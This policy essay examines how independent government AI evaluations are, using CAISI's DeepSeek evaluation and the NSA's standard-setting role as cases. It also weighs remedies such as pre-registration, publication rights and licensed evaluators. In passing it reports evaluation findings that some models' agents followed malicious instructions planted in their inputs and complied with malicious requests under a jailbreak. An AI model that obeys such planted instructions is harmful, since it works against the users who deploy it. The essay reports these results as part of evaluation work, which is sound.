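The obvious way to get a more relevant test is to let the people who will use the result help design it. The argument that this threatens independence runs as follows:

1. A test helps with a decision only if it fits that decision.
2. The people making the decision know best what it turns on.
3. Whoever sets the question and the threshold influences the result.
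4. Decision-makers often have a stake in the result.
5. Involving them can therefore make a test more relevant and less independent at the same time.

The second premise is the weakest. Officials know their deadlines, their legal powers and what evidence a court would accept, but they may not know enough about AI to ask a good question. Asking whether a model is "safe", for example, is too vague to help anyone design a test. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews in early 2024, people in the field were still asking regulators to say what they needed.

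The third premise is hard to deny, since changing the number of attempts or the point of comparison can reverse a verdict. Whether the fourth holds depends on the case. A government may want to show that its own companies are ahead, or avoid admitting that it allowed a dangerous release. But a government that wants to protect its hospitals from cyberattacks has good reason to want accurate results. A government's stake is most likely to distort results that it plans to use to persuade others.

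The earlier example can show how much a loss of independence might cost. Suppose the official test clears half of all dangerous models instead of 10% of them, and still wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The expected cost rises to

(0.10 × 0.50 × 100) + (0.095 × 20) = 6.9

so the test saves 3.1 units instead of 6.3. The bias has destroyed half its value. An independent test of the wrong danger would save nothing, so a policymaker who had to choose would be better off with the biased one. With enough bias, though, a relevant test becomes worthless too, and officials who don't know about the bias will trust it more than they should.

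### Whether setting the question sets the answer

Defenders of public involvement can reply that choosing a question doesn't determine its answer. A minister can ask whether a foreign model is easier to hijack than a domestic one, but the request doesn't change how easy either model is to hijack. Similarly, a prosecutor decides what to charge someone with, but a jury decides whether they did it.

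This reply works for a single question whose answer nobody knows. It is weaker when an official can choose among many questions and already has a good idea of the answers. Suppose a foreign and a domestic model each do better on five of ten measures. If an official picks four measures at random, the probability that all four favour the domestic model is

5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 × 2/7 ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. An official who has seen the results can pick four such measures every time. Every number in the resulting report would be correct, and the overall impression would be wrong.

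The reply also holds only if officials would publish unwelcome results. If they release only the results they like, the public will get a distorted picture even when the evaluators are honest.

Another reply is that keeping officials out of evaluation design doesn't make it neutral, because evaluators who choose their own questions have interests too. Leicht observes that alarming findings about what a model can do attract the most attention, which can draw evaluators away from less dramatic work on how models usually behave. He also points out that some funders support both evaluation groups and the organisations lobbying for mandatory evaluations.

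### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. President Trump had directed CAISI in his AI Action Plan to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. The government had therefore chosen the subject of the evaluation, and it had an obvious preference about the result. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) notes that the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI".

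According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The main findings were:

- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
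- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material.
- With a common jailbreaking technique, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
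- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Some of this was useful to a company deciding which model should handle its email. The hijacking result would have been more useful if NIST's summary had included the underlying rates. Twelve times as likely could mean a hijacking rate of 12% instead of 1%, or 60% instead of 5%, and a company might accept the first risk but not the second.

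The main published criticism is Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He calls the report a political hit piece and says that CAISI should have tested other open models and older American models, and should have tested for American bias. He also objects to private benchmarks that outsiders cannot reproduce. Hartford has a stake of his own, since he makes uncensored open models.

Some of his objections are unconvincing. CAISI did include an American open model, gpt-oss, though adding Meta's or Mistral's would have made it easier to separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open. He stresses that a downloaded DeepSeek model sends no data to China, which is important for privacy, but a downloaded model can still follow malicious instructions hidden in an email. Older American models would be a poor comparison for someone choosing a model in 2025, although they could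 help show whether DeepSeek had simply spent less on safety training.

His point about bias is much stronger. CAISI counted narratives from the Chinese government but ran no matching test for American ones. American models were always likely to do well on a test of Chinese narratives, so the choice of test largely determined the result. The result may also matter less to people who use the models in English. In CAISI's later test of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST reports that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

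The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, went further than the evidence when he announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes its statement that including models in the report did not "assert their superiority over any other model". CAISI also described the results as preliminary and acknowledged that its measurements had known limitations, but the secretary's statement left out these caveats.

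The best defence of CAISI is that it later asked the same question under the same plan and published the opposite answer. In 2025 it found that an American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini, was cheaper than DeepSeek's for similar performance. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reported that the new DeepSeek model cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also said that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly.

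Even when benchmarks are chosen in advance, evaluators have some discretion over how to combine the scores. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, so the single benchmark for abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek did badly, counted as much as all three for mathematics, on which it did well. CAISI used a more sophisticated statistical model, but with simple averages, DeepSeek V4 trails Anthropic's Opus 4.6 either way, by 7.7 percentage points if each subject counts equally and by 4.8 if each benchmark does. Officials who wanted to describe the gap as large or small could have found a defensible method to support either description.

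The government clearly preferred one answer, but outsiders can check much of the evidence. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, they can rerun the public tests and challenge the results.

### The NSA as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists objects that, under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the classified standard for covered frontier models and decides whether a model meets it. If the standard is wrong, no outside expert is in a position to notice.

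Suppose the NSA sets its threshold by how many serious software flaws a model finds, but the danger comes from models that combine several minor ones. A dangerous model would score below the threshold, and the agency would take the low score as a sign that its system was working. A second body applying the test might also miss the problem, but it would have less reason to defend the original design.

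The agency also has its own interests. Models that can find software flaws would help it spy as well as defend American networks, and a lower threshold would make more models eligible for government access before release. The White House order partly addresses this by requiring appropriate limits on how the government uses the models, but it does not define them. The administration's dislike of burdensome rules could instead raise the threshold. No public evidence shows that either interest has influenced the threshold.

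Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the final decision rests with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, is more worried that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give its auditors a role. She notes that government decisions on drugs and vehicle safety, by contrast, involve published criteria, public comment or records that others can later review.

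The reasons for giving the NSA both jobs are also reasons to value policy relevance. The agency knows how real attackers work, would use the results to defend networks, and can change a threshold quickly when attacks change. Because it needs accurate results for its own work, it has less reason to rate American models too favorably than a commerce secretary who promotes them abroad. UK AISI also tests many of the same models and could reveal a serious mistake by the NSA.

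These are good reasons for the NSA to help write the test, but weaker reasons for it to have the final say. In the DeepSeek case, the government had a stake in the result but published enough for critics to debate it. With the NSA's benchmark, the public has to trust that the agency asked the right question, chose a sensible threshold and applied it consistently.

### What the remedies would cost

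One remedy is to have one body set the question, another design and run the test, and a third judge the result. For a cyber evaluation, a civilian department could describe the decision it faces, the NSA could write the tasks, and an outside panel could compare the results with a threshold set beforehand. This would make it harder for any one body to produce the answer it wanted.

Dividing the work takes time, and the designers may answer a slightly different question from the one officials meant to ask. CNAS (2026), a research institute in Washington, describes Order 14409's structure as a "three-headed hydra" because it involves several economic and security agencies. The order divides the work but leaves the final judgement in one place. Dividing the work also helps little if the body with the largest stake gives the verdict. In the DeepSeek case, CAISI ran the test and a politician announced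 what the results meant.

Registering the method in advance takes fewer resources. The plan could name the models, comparisons, tasks, weights and threshold, and state what officials will do if the result falls above or below that threshold. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that evaluators record such a plan, explain any later changes, and report planned tests separately from exploratory ones. Testers could still investigate unexpected results. The main weakness is that registration doesn't stop officials from choosing a one-sided question. If CAISI had registered its test of Chinese narratives, the test would still have lacked an American counterpart. Someone outside the government should therefore be able to comment on the plan before testing starts.

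A right to publish would make it harder for officials to suppress unwelcome findings. After the White House told CAISI to stop publishing, members of both parties objected. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Khanna (2026), a Democrat in the House, complained in August about the refusal to publish findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content. The government had ordered evaluations to warn people about Chinese models, but it was now withholding some of the findings.

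Since the order to stop came from the White House, an agency's own policy would offer little protection, and Congress would probably have to write the right to publish into law. Publication can help attackers or expose company secrets. The law could therefore let officials withhold details for a fixed period but require them to publish the question, the overall result and its uncertainty. Developers might then share less under voluntary agreements, which would hurt a testing body that cannot compel access.

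The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to assess the standards used to evaluate AI models. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government. They have secure facilities and staff with experience in AI and cybersecurity, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

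The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. Under the proposal, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. An engineer at a centre could find a mistake in the NSA's threshold and hesitate to report it for fear of embarrassing an important client. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers both manageable. Time may be the harder problem, because the order gives the government at most 30 days with a model. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026). The centres could avoid much of the delay by reviewing the benchmark before a model arrived.

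Independent verification organisations are a more ambitious remedy. They would be licensed expert bodies that check AI systems against set requirements. Several states have acted on the idea in 2026:

| State | What the law does |
|---|---|
| California | Lets organisations apply for official designation, but does not require developers to use them |
| Connecticut | Sets up a pilot with up to five organisations |
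| Illinois | Requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| Virginia | Orders a study of whether the idea would work |

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed through the Commerce Department.

Licensing alone would leave a conflict of interest in place, because a company could still hire the most agreeable licensed evaluator. The experiment in Gujarat suggests a stronger version, in which companies pay into a central fund and someone else assigns the evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations* adds an arbitrator for disputes over access, and would let evaluators conclude that they had too little evidence to judge, so a company could no longer get a clean report by withholding information.

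This system would be slow to build, because few people are qualified and many of them move in the same social circles as AI companies' employees and share their views about risk. Whoever licenses and assigns the evaluators would also gain much of the power that companies lose. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have made CAISI the main licensing body. NIST lists ensuring American dominance of international standards among CAISI's tasks, so a foreign developer might reasonably doubt that CAISI would license evaluators neutrally.

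Finally, a government could commission several competing tests of the same danger. Different teams are less likely to share one stake or one blind spot, but someone has to decide how to combine their verdicts. Suppose three independent tests each miss 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones:

| A model counts as dangerous if | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly flagged |
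|---|---|---|
| Any test flags it | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| At least two tests flag it | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| All three tests flag it | 65.7% | 0.01% |

Officials should choose the rule before they see the verdicts, because choosing it afterward would give them back most of the influence that competing tests had taken from them. Three tests cost roughly three times as much as one and put three times the demand on a very small pool of evaluators, so competing tests make the most sense for the few results that could stop a release.

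### Whether tests matter without the power to block

Some critics think the focus on independence is misplaced, because evaluations change little unless someone can stop a release. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators depend on regulations that don't exist and draw effort away from passing such rules. It also argues that companies should have to prove their models safe, instead of outsiders having to prove them dangerous. The writer knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or constrained before release.

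Leicht also argues that evaluators lose credibility if they keep announcing alarming results and companies keep releasing the models without disaster. People learn to ignore the results, and opponents of regulation can cite the releases as evidence that the evaluators were wrong. He suggests attaching a clear recommendation to each evaluation, ranging from unrestricted release to no release, so that others can later judge whether the warning was justified.

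The objection has some force, because the test in the opening example would have no value if nobody could delay the model. But people can respond to a result in other ways. Anthropic strengthened its protections on Claude Opus 4 after worrying test results, without a regulator ordering it. Commenters on the ControlAI adviser's essay replied that some regulations exist, and that legislators find it easier to require testing when competent testers are already working. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order companies to restrict or withdraw a model.

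The American government also stopped a release in June 2026 by imposing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In an interview for PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a reporter described it as the first known time the government had told a leading AI company to shut off its models. The shutdown followed a warning from Amazon, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. The government's own tests do not seem to have been the reason. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) relays a source's claim that Anthropic had completed testing with the government before the release.

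The government could block a release in that case, but had no settled rule connecting a test result to the decision. A power to block makes evaluations matter only if officials use the results when deciding whether to block a release. The wording of such a rule also matters. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress would have the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". Evaluators might be able to show that a model could help with an attack long before they could show that an attack was imminent.

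Giving evaluations more consequences would also put more pressure on the evaluators. A company has little reason to fight a test that nobody will act on, but a verdict that keeps its best model off the market may cost it billions of dollars. Politicians would care more about the result too. The European Commission can already choose the question, run the test, judge the result and order a withdrawal, which puts even more authority in one body than the NSA has under Order 14409. Companies can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before it imposes a fine, but the public has no guarantee of seeing the test if the Commission lets a model stay on the market.
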